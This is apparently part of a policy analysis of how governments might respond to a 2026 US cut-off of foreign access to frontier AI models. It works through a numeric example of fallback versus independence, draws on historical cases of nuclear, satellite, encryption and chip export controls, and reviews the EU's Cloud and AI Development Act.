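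Clayton and colleagues also find that a country can get much of its security at little economic cost. A hegemon's power rises steeply as it approaches complete control of an input, so the difference between controlling 95% and 85% is large. As a rough illustration, suppose a standard production function of the kind they use, with an elasticity of substitution (how easily one input replaces another) of 3. Losing a supplier with 95% of the market would make the input about 4.5 times as expensive, compared with about 2.6 times for a supplier with 85%. A modest alternative can therefore remove much of the danger while most business stays with the foreign supplier. However, their estimates cover finance and manufacturing, and nobody knows how easily one frontier model replaces another across the economy.

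The June directive does not fit this theory well. In the theory, the hegemon threatens to cut firms off to get something from them, and it never has to carry out the threat because they all accept its offer. In June, the United States cut everyone off and apparently asked foreign governments for nothing. A government that depends on such a supplier needs to plan for interruptions as well as demands.

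### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Access to foreign models is worth 100 a year to a country. In any year there is a probability p of a cut-off, which would cost the country 60. Its government has three options:

- **Dependence.** It relies on foreign models and prepares nothing. The expected value is 100 − 60p.
- **Fallback capacity.** It keeps using foreign models but spends 5 a year on an alternative, which reduces the loss from a cut-off to 20. The expected value is 95 − 20p.
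- **Full independence.** It uses only domestic models, which costs 25 a year in money and lost quality. The value is 75 whatever foreign governments do.

| Yearly probability of a cut-off | Dependence | Fallback capacity | Full independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 97 | 94 | 75 |
| 0.125 | 92.5 | 92.5 | 75 |
| 0.2 | 88 | 91 | 75 |
| 0.5 | 70 | 85 | 75 |

Fallback capacity lowers the annual payoff by 5 but saves 40 in a year with a cut-off, so it beats dependence once p, the annual probability of a cut-off, exceeds 0.125, or one cut-off every eight years. It beats full independence for every p below 1. Even a government that cared only about its worst year would have no reason to choose independence, because a cut-off would leave it with 75 under either policy. A fallback also reduces the most that a coercive supplier could demand from 60 to 20.

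With these numbers, fear of a cut-off changes a state's policy but doesn't lead it to wall off its own models, though other numbers can give a different result. If the June directive persuaded a government that p was 0.2 instead of 0.05, it should start paying for a fallback and keep using American models.

The quality of the fallback matters most. If it reduced the loss only to 50, it would never be the best choice, and the government should do nothing until p reached about 0.42 and then go straight to independence. Woodward and Rogoyski report a British and American government assessment of Kimi K3, an open-weight model that Moonshot AI released in July 2026. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the leading American models reached step 28.5. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest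 closed models. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the gap would probably be smaller for an ordinary customer.

If they lost access to a foreign model, a ministry that uses AI to summarise documents could probably switch to an open-weight model without much trouble, but a team looking for weaknesses in a country's power grid might lose a lot. infoLibre's *Inteligencia artificial* makes a related distinction between losing Fable 5, an ordinary business risk because it was a commercial product with competitors, and losing Mythos 5, which only trusted partners had. Chatham House noted that the directive cut off cyber defenders in partner countries, among others. A government might therefore be right to depend on foreign models for office work but pay for a fallback in cyber defence.

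Countries could also make independence cheaper by sharing the cost. Suppose 20 of the 25 goes to developing a model, which partners can split equally, and each country pays the other 5 itself. With five partners, independence costs each country 9 and is worth 91, the same as fallback capacity at p = 0.2. With a sixth, independence becomes the better choice, and each new member lowers the cost for the next. This is the doom loop again, though the countries that join would not necessarily regret it.

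Independence may not get cheaper, because the cost of frontier models is rising so fast that adding partners might only keep each one's bill from growing. *Sovereign AI* (2025) adds that money spent on a model achieves little if a country's data or computing infrastructure lags. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that most states can control where and how they run a model, but cannot train frontier models at the leaders' pace. They recommend that states pool capacity with neighbours, use open-weight models and negotiate guarantees of access.

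The length of a cut-off matters too. If a year without access costs 60, and shorter interruptions cost proportionately less, an 18-day cut-off like June's would cost about 3, which is less than the annual price of the fallback. A government that expected only cut-offs like that should not pay for the fallback, even if it expected one every year. Preparing makes sense only if the next cut-off is longer or comes when the country relies on AI much more.

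### Why a rival reasons differently from an ally

Unlike an ally, a rival may never have had access to lose. Anthropic had refused China access to Mythos from the start, according to infoLibre. In the example, a rival should treat p as close to 1, which makes dependence worth only 40 and gives it a strong reason to build its own models. A new American restriction then changes little, because the rival had already stopped counting on access. It probably turned to self-reliance after some earlier loss. Farrell and Newman trace China's push for domestic chips partly to an American decision to cut off the telecoms company ZTE.

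A rival with frontier models of its own also has to decide whether to let others use them. *Economic Power in International Trade* (2026) cites the economist Albert Hirschman's argument that a country depends more on a trading partner that would be harder to replace, both as a buyer and as a seller. An exporter gains influence over customers who cannot easily switch suppliers, but it also comes to depend on their business.

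*Tradeable Import Certificates for Strategic Supply Security* (2026) offers a simple formula for what happens when one state threatens another. If the two bargain on equal terms, the threatened state makes a concession worth

x = ½(Lᵢ − Lⱼ),

where Lᵢ is the domestic political pressure that a trade crisis would put on its own leaders and Lⱼ is the pressure on the leaders who made the threat. If the pressures are 30 and 10, the concession is worth 10. If the threatened state can withhold something valuable and raise the other side's pressure to 30, it concedes nothing. A rival with important exports can therefore use an outbound control as a defence. An ally with little to withhold can mostly only reduce its own losses, and fallback capacity does that.

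A rival also has reasons to stay open. Clayton and colleagues, who had Chinese manufacturing in mind, show that a dominant state may gain by selling cheaply, because cheap imports discourage other countries from building their own industries and keep them dependent. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, sees the same strategy in AI, where China gives away model weights and profits from selling services to go with them. Each American cut-off makes this offer more attractive. The Straits Times warned that the United States should not give other countries a reason to team up with China.

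On that reasoning, China should respond to American restrictions by opening up further. But publishing weights gives a state little leverage, because it can't take them back. To have leverage, China would have to control hosting, updates or the next version. American companies and intelligence agencies can also download anything China publishes, which matters little while Chinese models are well behind but more as they catch up. A rival may therefore close its models because they have improved, and American policy may mainly affect when it does so.

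This suggests that allies will usually respond to American restrictions by arranging a fallback, and occasionally by restricting foreign models to give a domestic one more users. Limits on foreign access to domestic models will probably come mainly from rivals, since few allies have a frontier model to withhold.

### Where the theory is weak

Nobody knows p, the yearly chance of a cut-off. The United States has imposed one such cut-off, under one administration, and a reasonable official could put the chance of another at 0.05 or at 0.3. In the example, if p is 0.05, buying a fallback wastes 3 a year and going fully independent wastes 22. If p is 0.3, failing to buy a fallback loses 7 a year. Uncertainty about p is therefore a fairly good reason to buy a cheap fallback, but a poor reason to go fully independent.

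Things other than American policy could also interrupt access. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that frontier developers carry unusually high debts for their income, so commercial trouble could make supply unstable. infoLibre argues that a cut-off hurts users just as much whether it results from a deliberate strategy or a badly judged scare. All of these causes count towards p. A government might therefore have paid for the same fallback even if the United States had never restricted anything, which makes it harder to credit the June directive with every sovereign AI programme that followed.

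A national AI company gains from a barrier against foreign models whatever p is, and a foreign cut-off gives it a better argument for one. It might persuade its government to choose independence at 75 over a fallback at 91, because the company receives much of the extra spending while the losses are spread thinly over everyone who uses AI. Companies that build products on American models will lobby against the barrier. Farrell and Newman therefore expect that a state's ability to resist depends partly on its autonomy from businesses that profit from the existing hub. The foreign restriction may still be a partial cause of a barrier that follows heavy lobbying, if the lobbyists would have failed without it.

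Clayton and colleagues treat each government as a single decision-maker that serves its consumers and can direct its firms without resistance, but real governments contain ministries that disagree. *Indirect Geoeconomic Influence* (2026) finds that the literature it builds on has no theory of how outside pressure passes through the parts of a state to become policy. *Tradeable Import Certificates* goes a little further by replacing national welfare with political pressure and allowing for a norm against giving in to coercion, under which people put up with some shortage before they blame their leaders. Where that norm is strong, a government can endure a short cut-off and has less need to wall off its own models.

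The supplier is not a single decision-maker either. In June 2026, one part of the US government was promoting American AI abroad while another was cutting foreigners off. The officials who sign such a letter do not bear the cost of lost exports, so they may not hold back to protect the country's reputation for reliability. This makes p harder to estimate and American promises harder to believe.

Finally, Clayton and colleagues assume a single hegemon, but frontier AI has two. *Pecuniary Externality, Ideology and Sphere of Influence (2022)* models two superpowers and finds that neither dominates when small countries depend on them only slightly. When small countries depend on them more, one superpower dominates, and when they depend on them more still, each superpower leads a club of equal size. A second supplier helps a country that the first has cut off, but it can cut the country off too.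 For many countries, the cheapest fallback against an American cut-off is a Chinese open-weight model. If China stopped releasing new weights, the old copies would still run but would fall further behind every year. In the example, the loss from an American cut-off would climb from 20 back towards 60, and once it passed 48, a fallback would no longer be the best choice at any value of p. Governments would then have to choose between depending on the United States and paying for independence, so restrictions by both suppliers could lead third countries to put up walls that one supplier's restrictions alone would not have caused.

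## What earlier American technology controls led other states to do

The United States restricted nuclear secrets, satellites, encryption and chips before it restricted AI models, and those earlier controls partly test whether restrictions spread. In each case, another country could respond by building an alternative, restricting its own exports, or both. A British bomb or a French satellite is evidence that a control can push other countries towards independence, but not that those countries restricted access to their own technology.

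### Nuclear weapons

British scientists worked with Americans on the atomic bomb during the Second World War. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, also called the McMahon Act, ended this collaboration. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The Mutual Defense Agreement*, the two countries could no longer share nuclear information and continued with separate programmes. The Atomic Archive's short history *Britain Goes Nuclear* dates Britain's first bomb test to 3 October 1952 and puts the yield at about 25 kilotons.

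Some of those involved gave the act part of the credit for Britain's bomb. The British engineer Sir William Leonard Owen, quoted in UK Defence Journal, thought it was one of the best things that had happened because "it made us work and think for ourselves along independent lines". But British scientists had started work on a bomb in 1941, and the ministers who approved the project in 1947 were also thinking of the Soviet Union and Britain's standing in the world. Britain would probably have wanted its own bomb anyway, and the act mainly meant it had to develop one without American help.

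About a month after the British atomic test, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, which made atomic bombs relatively obsolete. In 1954 Britain decided to build a hydrogen bomb too, and it first tested one successfully on 8 November 1957, five years after the Americans.

Britain's independent programme then helped it regain access to American nuclear information. Congress loosened the law in 1954 and again in 1958, in ways that favoured countries that had already made substantial progress on their own. The two governments signed a new agreement on 3 July 1958. Under it, according to the journal Disarmament Diplomacy, they exchange classified information to improve each other's weapon design and manufacture. Britain stopped testing alone and came to depend on the United States again, though from a stronger position than in 1946.

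Britain kept its nuclear secrets from most of the world, as every nuclear state does, but not to punish the United States. Its governments spent much of those 12 years trying to restore the exchange of nuclear information between the two countries.

### Satellites

On 15 March 1999 the United States moved the licensing of commercial satellite exports from the Commerce Department to the State Department, placing satellites and their parts under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the rules for weapons. Congress had ordered the change amid fears that American satellite companies were helping China improve its rockets. The rules also applied to foreign satellites with American parts, so a European manufacturer needed American permission to deliver such a satellite and could not expect permission to launch it from China.

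European companies responded by designing satellites without American parts. *The Myth of ITAR-Free*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, traces the first marketing of "ITAR-free" satellites to the French company Alcatel Space in 2002. Via Satellite's *ITAR* (2008) describes one such satellite, Palapa-D, which Thales Alenia Space was then building for the Indonesian operator Indosat. Because it had no American parts, Indosat could launch it on a Chinese rocket. Com Dev, a supplier of satellite components, told the magazine that it had also reduced its American purchases because it found the delays in getting licences unacceptable, although it had not been refused anything outright.

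American companies lost market share over the same years, but estimates of how much vary widely. CSIS quotes one from a report on satellite manufacturing. TerraDaily, a space news site, covered another from an early study of commercial satellites. Issue Number One, a site run by the City University of New York's journalism school, cites a third from the industry's trade association, on satellite sales.

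| Source | American share before | American share after |
|---|---|---|
| CSIS | 63% (1996–98) | 41% (2002–05) |
| TerraDaily | 75% (ten-year average) | 45% (2000) |
| Issue Number One | 75% (1995) | 25% (2005) |

Companies order few large satellites in any year, so a handful of contracts can change these percentages a lot. TerraDaily reports 13 orders for Californian manufacturers in 2000 and 16 for their European competitors. That gave the Californians 45% of the total, but they would have had 55% if three of the European orders had gone to them instead. The drop in 2000 also came two years before anyone marketed an ITAR-free satellite, so European satellites without American parts cannot explain it, though licensing delays might.

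Estimates of the money lost are also inconsistent. The Space Review, drawing partly on conversations with satellite executives, put American manufacturers' losses at $2.5 billion to $6 billion in total since 1999. Members of the trade association, who wanted looser rules, as the executives did, claimed in a survey that the regulations cost them $20.8 billion a year, though many of them also make many products other than satellites.

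The State Department accepted that American companies had lost business but also blamed stronger competition and technical faults in American satellites, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Satellite-Export Curbs Hurting U.S. Makers, Study Says*. Even an official of the National Association of Manufacturers, which thought the rules had done serious harm, conceded in Via Satellite's *Recovering from ITAR Possibly Tough for U.S. Satellite Industry* (2011) that changes in technology and demand made the loss hard to quantify. The best evidence that the rules had an effect is therefore how companies responded. Alcatel removed American parts from its satellites and advertised that it had done so, which makes sense only if customers cared about the rules. According to The Space Review, Alcatel's market share rose from about 10% in 1998 to over 20% in 2004, though some of that growth may have had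 other causes.

ITAR-free satellites appealed to buyers because they came with fewer restrictions, including on launches from China, so the American control made the rest of the market more open. European governments did not respond with a munitions list of their own for American buyers. Congress used the defence act for 2013 to let the president loosen the American rules.

### Encryption

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Each extra bit in a key doubles the number of possible keys, so trying every 56-bit key takes about 65,000 times as long as trying every 40-bit one. Before 1996, American law treated encryption with keys of more than 40 bits as a munition, according to the Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology*. Late that year, the Clinton administration moved non-military encryption to the Commerce Department. Companies could then export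 some products with keys of up to 56 bits if they submitted plans to add "recovery" features, which would let an authorised third party unlock the data.

Foreign programmers could develop encryption without an American licence. In *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999) counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, including at least 167 that used strong encryption. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, concluded that the controls were at best futile, pointing out that the source code for most of the popular strong methods was free to download from sites beyond the reach of US law.

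Supporters of the controls replied that the foreign products were worse. In a report that referred to a classified survey of 28 products, the Commerce Department judged American encryption superior overall. The department blacked out its analysis of the foreign systems in the public version, so outsiders could not check the claim. Hoffman and colleagues' count does not settle the matter either, because it measures neither quality nor sales. The growth of the internet was also creating demand for encryption everywhere, so the count cannot show how many of the products would have existed without the controls.

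The administration announced a much looser encryption export policy on 16 September 1999, three months after the survey's findings reached Congress, and published the regulations on 14 January 2000. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) says the new policy kept a review of products before sale, reporting after export, and licensing for sales of strong encryption to foreign governments, armed forces and "nations of concern". CSPRI's *Survey of World Wide Availability of Cryptographic Products*, a note from the university institute behind the survey, says only that the survey "arguably" led to changes. American software companies had also been lobbying for looser controls for years, so foreign competition was probably one cause among several.

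Other governments restricted encryption exports mostly by joint agreement, through the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose member states agree on common lists of goods with military uses. In December 1998 the members simplified many of their encryption controls and, at American urging, extended them to some mass-market software. To the extent that restrictions spread, they did so because the United States asked its partners to adopt them, not because the partners were trying to protect themselves against American policy.

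### Chips since 2022

In October 2022, BIS restricted exports to China of advanced computing chips and the equipment for making them, and tightened the rules in 2023 and 2024. China had already been subsidising a domestic chip industry for years, so some of what followed would have happened without the controls.

Chinese companies have since replaced a large part of their Nvidia purchases. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, claimed that his company had about 95% of the Chinese market before the controls, according to the Associated Press report *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026). The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market* reported that the research firm IDC put Nvidia's share at 55% in 2025 and the combined share of Chinese makers at 41%. In the first half of 2026, Nvidia had 34% and the Chinese company Huawei 28%, according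 to IDC figures in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Exame's *A Nvidia perde terreno na China. Até onde as chinesas podem avançar?* (2026) reported that Huawei shipped 572,000 chips in those six months, up from a little over 300,000 a year earlier, while Nvidia's shipments fell by 44% to 678,000.

These shares count chips, and a Huawei chip is less powerful than one of Nvidia's best. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues on this ground against loosening the controls. It assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 AI chips in 2025, 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, which the council called very aggressive assumptions. Even then, it calculated, Huawei would produce only about 5% of Nvidia's worldwide computing power in 2025 and 2% in 2027. The 2025 assumption was about right, since IDC recorded 812,000 Huawei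 shipments, but in the first half of 2026 Huawei was well short of the pace needed for 2 million. Because the comparison is with Nvidia's worldwide sales, it is a better measure of how far China is behind the United States in computing power than of how much of its own demand China can meet.

China has gone furthest in replacing American chips for inference (running trained models). Exame reports that shipments in China of graphics processors, the type most used for training, fell by 26% in the first half of 2026, while shipments of other AI chips rose by almost 80%. Four Chinese companies supplied 95% of those other chips. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown silicon suppliers gain traction* finds that Chinese chips offer real competition in inference but not in training, for which many Chinese companies still want Nvidia chips badly enough to buy smuggled ones.

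#### What the controls caused

An earlier control allows a cleaner comparison than market shares, which cannot separate the effect of American controls from that of Chinese subsidies. In 2006 BIS proposed restricting exports to China in 77 product categories with possible military uses. It dropped 18 of them before imposing the rule in 2007. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) compares Chinese firms that had imported the restricted products with firms that had imported only the dropped ones. Relative to the second group, the affected firms raised their research spending by 49.1% and their patent applications by 41.3%. Their Chinese suppliers more than quadrupled their patent applications related to the restricted goods.

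The affected firms still went without much of what they had been buying. Their imports of the restricted products from all countries fell by 55.4% relative to the earlier average, so other foreign suppliers did not make up for the lost American goods. Patents are evidence that firms tried to develop replacements, but not that they succeeded. BIS had also considered whether China could get a product elsewhere when deciding which products to drop, so the restricted goods may have been the ones that most needed a domestic replacement.

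Losing American partners may reduce firms' patenting, the opposite of the effect of losing American goods. Patenting fell among Chinese firms that the United States put on its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to buy American technology. Firms that had previously worked with American partners accounted for the whole decline.

*Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026) studies the recent controls using monthly exports to China from January 2017 to August 2024. It compares products covered by four rounds of American controls with products and destinations that the controls left alone. American chip exports to China fell by 21%. Exports of chipmaking equipment from other countries rose by an average of 66.2%, or about $11.45 billion a year, with increases of 139% for the European Union and 65% for Japan. Taiwan was the exception, and its exports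 of both chips and equipment fell.

This differs from what happened after the 2007 rule, probably because Europe and Japan already made good chipmaking equipment and Chinese companies were buying all they could to build factories at home. America's allies therefore supplied part of China's alternative. As with encryption, American pressure also led allies to restrict some of their own sales. Japan and the Netherlands introduced controls on certain equipment in 2023.

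Chinese developers also learned to manage with weaker chips. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) cites DeepSeek, whose V3 and R1 models relied on the H800, a chip that Nvidia designed for China to comply with the first American limits. DeepSeek used a few thousand of them and, according to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026), wrote software to work around their slower connections. DeepSeek adapted to the limits this way while still using American chips.

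#### Continued dependence and the relaxation of December 2025

China's remaining dependence became clear when BIS restricted the renting of chips abroad in November 2026. Overseas data centres supplied roughly 30% of the AI computing power available to Chinese firms, according to an analyst in The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back*. The president of Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, said the rule "sets everyone back in China". Domestic factories could not quickly fill the gap. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, was running at 98% of capacity, and customers such as DeepSeek faced waits of more than a year for the newest chips.

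In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200, a more powerful chip than the earlier rules allowed, to approved Chinese customers. In January, BIS replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists conditions including testing in the United States, a 25% tariff on chips passing through the country, and a cap on shipments at half the volume sold to American customers. According to Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears*, the administration reasoned that restricting China's access would only give the market to Huawei. Foreign substitution, or fear of it, had helped to loosen an American control, though Nvidia had also lobbied hard for the change.

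By then Beijing was urging companies to buy domestic chips, and in November 2026 it was still withholding permission for about 600,000 H200s to enter from Hong Kong. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in sales of licensed chips to China for the quarter that ended on 25 October, but then stopped shipping them without explaining why. China also adopted a rule that chipmakers should get half of their equipment from domestic suppliers, which The Decoder calls a direct response to American controls. A former employee of Naura, a Chinese equipment maker, told the publication that SMIC and others had hardly given domestic suppliers a chance until the restrictions left them no choice.

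These are barriers against foreign technology, and they outlasted the American restriction that preceded them. That is more consistent with a government protecting itself against another cut-off than with one retaliating for the last. It is also consistent with a government that had always wanted to protect Huawei's sales and could justify doing so more easily because of American policy.

China also restricted its own exports. On 3 December 2024, a day after Washington extended its chip controls, Beijing banned sales to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in chips and weapons. Tom's Hardware's *China threatens 'countermeasures'* reports that a truce has suspended the ban until November 2027. The ban's speed, its single target and its suspension under a deal suggest retaliation. According to the Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response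 before Trump summit* (2026), the truce rests on a tacit bargain in which Washington held back new technology restrictions and China kept exporting minerals. After the November rule, a foreign ministry spokesman accused the United States of breaking the two countries' common understandings and promised "necessary measures", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026).

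China is thus the only state in the four cases that clearly did both. It could restrict something American industry needed and could not easily buy elsewhere.

### The machines China has not replaced

The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which uses light of a very short wavelength to print circuits on silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines, which cost around $250 million each. In 2018, the United States began pressing the Dutch government to block sales to China, and ASML says it has never sold an EUV machine there.

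China has tried to replace the restricted technology. American Affairs describes a network of some 2,000 companies around Huawei, with about 30 organisations working on advanced lithography. Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that a team including former ASML engineers had completed a prototype lithography machine in Shenzhen in early 2025. It produced extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light but no working chips. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

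An EUV machine is very hard to copy because so many parts have to work together. It hits drops of molten tin with a laser 50,000 times a second and focuses the resulting light with mirrors that take months to make. The Chinese team struggled most with these optics, which ASML gets from the German company Zeiss. The team had to salvage parts from older machines and buy others second-hand, sometimes through intermediaries. A team can learn much of the design from documents and former employees, but it cannot get the mirrors or a network of specialised suppliers that way.

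A separate prototype, which the Chinese start-up Langdao Silex showed in 2026, illustrates the gap. It is only a light source, with a claimed output of 15 watts, compared with the 250-watt class that ASML introduced for commercial production in 2018–19. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* suggests that the company measured its output at a point in the machine that gives a higher reading. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) reports that experts doubt China can build a viable EUV machine within a decade. It also suggests that such announcements help to attract funding and to press Washington to lift its restrictions.

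China has done better with the older generation, which uses deep ultraviolet light and which ASML did sell there. In *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*, Li (2026) reported in July that Chinese production had begun, though only for limited commercial use. China has also had little time to develop its own EUV machine since the control began. ASML needed 18 years to get from its first prototype to commercial chips, and a Chinese machine in the 2030s would still be a substitute, though a late one.

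### Which cases AI models resemble

Open-weight models are most like encryption software, because anyone can copy them at almost no cost. But a competent programmer could write a strong encryption program from a published description, while training a frontier model also takes computing power that a paper can't provide. Downloading a model's weights therefore lets a country use that model but doesn't give it the means to train a newer one.

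Training a frontier model is closer in cost to developing the bomb or the EUV machine. A determined state may build its own, as Britain did with the bomb, and find that the leader has moved on. The knowledge needed to train a model seems to spread more easily than the knowledge needed to make the Zeiss mirrors in an EUV machine, since DeepSeek built competitive models within a few years using inferior chips. But chips are the bottleneck, so China's failure to replace EUV machines also limits how many frontier models it can train.

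None of the four is a close precedent for restricting hosted access. Satellites already in orbit kept working when the State Department refused a licence, and Nvidia chips already installed in China still work. But a provider can cut off every foreign user of a hosted model the same evening a restriction is issued. Rented computing power is the closest case, but the November 2026 rule gave existing data centres 90 days to obtain a licence. Users of hosted models have nothing already installed that would keep working, so they have more reason to prepare before a cut-off than satellite buyers had.

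The satellite case is probably still the best guide to how allies would behave. The American rules were slow and hard to predict, so companies in friendly countries bought products the rules didn't cover, and their governments didn't close off anything of their own. But European satellite makers were already strong competitors, while few AI developers outside the United States and China are. An ally that wanted to retaliate would probably have to restrict something American companies need other than AI models, as China did with gallium. The Netherlands, for example, could restrict ASML's machines.

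## How the European Union has responded

By early December 2026, the European Union had passed no new law to keep foreign AI models out or to stop foreigners from using European ones. It was negotiating laws to reduce its dependence on foreign technology, but the European Commission had proposed them nine days before the US directive. After June, European leaders discussed AI at much greater length than before, but they had not agreed on how to pay for their plans.

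### The reaction in June

On 14 June, two days after the directive, the Commission said it was assessing the effect on European users and added that measures against the risks of advanced AI should not discriminate against partners, according to Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026). The next day Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technological sovereignty, called Europe "an economic opportunity, not a security risk". She said the episode showed why Europe needed technological sovereignty, the EU's term for being able to act without depending on technology that others can withhold.

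The Commission was asking for equal treatment, which would restore Europeans' access, and for sovereignty, which would make them need that access less. It did not threaten countermeasures. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier described the risks as a "shared challenge", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*.

Individual politicians went further. Semafor reported that the restrictions had united European leaders in calling for frontier models of their own. The Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, relaying a Politico article, listed some of their proposals. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister who is running for president, wanted a "Buy European Tech Act" and priority access to low-carbon electricity for European companies. The Finnish MEP Aura Salla wanted to keep Europe's data and market for European technology. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green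 MEP, suggested pooling computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. Salla's proposal would probably restrict foreign suppliers, and Philippe's might, but Lagodinsky's would only add capacity.

The EU's heads of government met in Brussels on 18 and 19 June, while the directive was still in force. Their 62 paragraphs of conclusions do not mention AI or Anthropic (European Council, 2026). Under competitiveness, the leaders called in general terms for "reducing dependencies". The closest they came to discussing a cut-off was a paragraph in which they stressed that international courts and their officials need unimpeded access to financial and other services. The omission suggests that the leaders did not treat the loss of two AI models as an emergency. It does not show that they were indifferent, because officials prepare most of such a text well in advance and the leaders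 also had wars in Ukraine and the Middle East to discuss.

### The package that came before the directive

The European Commission presented its technological sovereignty package on 3 June. The Commission's *Commission proposes tech sovereignty package to strengthen Europe's digital autonomy and resilience* (2026) lists four parts: a revised Chips Act, the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA), a strategy for open-source software, and a roadmap for digital technology and AI in the energy sector. Only the two acts would be binding law. Work on them had begun long before. Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, recommended a cloud and AI act in his 2024 report on European competitiveness.

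The European Commission had already considered the risk of a cut-off. The explanatory memorandum for its *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) warns of cases in which "unilateral decisions by third-country actors could disrupt service provision". The Commission was mainly concerned about cloud computing, where three non-EU companies hold over 70% of the European market. EU providers' share fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has not recovered.

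CADA would set up four levels of assurance for cloud services. Großwald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement* summarises what each would require:

- **Level 1:** the infrastructure is in the EU.
- **Level 2:** the provider can demonstrate that it is independent of non-EU countries.
- **Level 3:** the provider also meets criteria on EU ownership, control and personnel.
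- **Level 4:** the whole supply chain is transparent and under control, with no interference from outside the EU.

Each member state would have to assess which level each public activity needs. A town library might need only level 1, while a defence ministry might need level 4. An American company could probably reach level 1 by building a data centre in Frankfurt, but its ownership would be a serious obstacle at level 3. The act would therefore close part of the public market to most American cloud providers, and the size of that part would depend on the national assessments.

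The act would also let public buyers use "EU-added-value" criteria when scoring bids, a milder preference that would help European suppliers without excluding others. Jones Day's *European Commission’s Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers* (2026) highlights another principle, "open source first", which would put sellers of proprietary software at a disadvantage wherever they are based.

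The act's effect on frontier models is less clear, because the assurance levels apply to cloud services. A ministry that used Claude through an American cloud would presumably fail a level 3 requirement. If it ran an open-weight model on a French company's servers, it might pass, even if the model came from California or Hangzhou. Raconteur's *EU Cloud and AI Development Act* notes that the proposal leaves open whether the requirements will differ between basic infrastructure, access to models through an API, and computing power for training.

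The Commission calls the framework non-discriminatory and says that companies from partner countries will have access if they reach the required level. According to European Parliament Research's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), several EU stakeholders support the proposal, but others, mostly from outside the EU, consider it discriminatory. According to Raconteur, defining a sovereign cloud narrowly, by European ownership and immunity from foreign law, would reserve the contracts for European companies. A broader definition that also counted performance and resilience could admit joint ventures with American firms.

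The largest sum in the package, €200 billion, is meant for data centres over the ten years to 2036, according to Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026). Chips would get an extra €120 billion, and another €100 billion would go to cloud services, AI and "gigafactories" (very large computing centres for training models). Open-source software would get €2 billion over seven years. Open Future points out that most of these sums are mobilisation targets, which are totals the Commission hopes public and private investors will reach together, rather than money the EU has set aside.

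### What changed after June

Any effect of the directive would show most clearly in Parliament's work on CADA. On 11 November the two members leading the bill, Diego Solier and Reinier van Lanschot, presented a draft report with their amendments. Van Lanschot said that Europe's critical systems "run on someone else’s technology, and someone else can switch it off" (quoted in Matheson, *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act*, 2026). Both members stressed that they wanted the EU to be able to act, compete and choose, rather than to close itself off.

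Their main change would extend the rules to private operators in highly critical sectors, such as energy and transport. According to techUK's *European Parliament CADA Draft Report Launched by Rapporteurs*, these operators would have to assess which of their activities need level 2, 3 or 4. The levels would apply to individual activities, so an electricity company might need a sovereign cloud for running the grid but could keep an American chatbot for writing advertisements. A common EU list would also leave member states much less freedom to decide which sectors belong at which level.

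These amendments would make the act stricter, and van Lanschot's remark fits what happened in June. However, the Commission's original text would already have allowed it to extend the risk assessments later, according to Jones Day, so the idea of widening them predates the directive. The amendments are also only a draft that Parliament has not adopted as its position.

On 13 November EU leaders met in Dublin for their first in-depth discussion of AI. Hürriyet Daily News' *EU leaders to discuss AI at summit next week* (2026) linked the meeting to European nervousness after the June cut-off. The preparatory note described in InfoCom's *Η ΕΕ βάζει στο τραπέζι τη χρηματοδότηση ευρωπαϊκών μοντέλων AI* (2026) identified dependence on foreign suppliers for advanced models, computing power, chips, cloud services and AI software. It also included the question of how public-sector demand could help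 a European AI market grow. Leaders gave AI considerably more attention than they had in the June conclusions.

They decided little, though. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said that Europe planned seven gigafactories and expected to mobilise about €30 billion for them, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). That is about 6% of the at least €500 billion she estimated technological sovereignty as a whole would take. She promised a financing proposal. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning* reports that leaders will return to AI on 5 February 2027.

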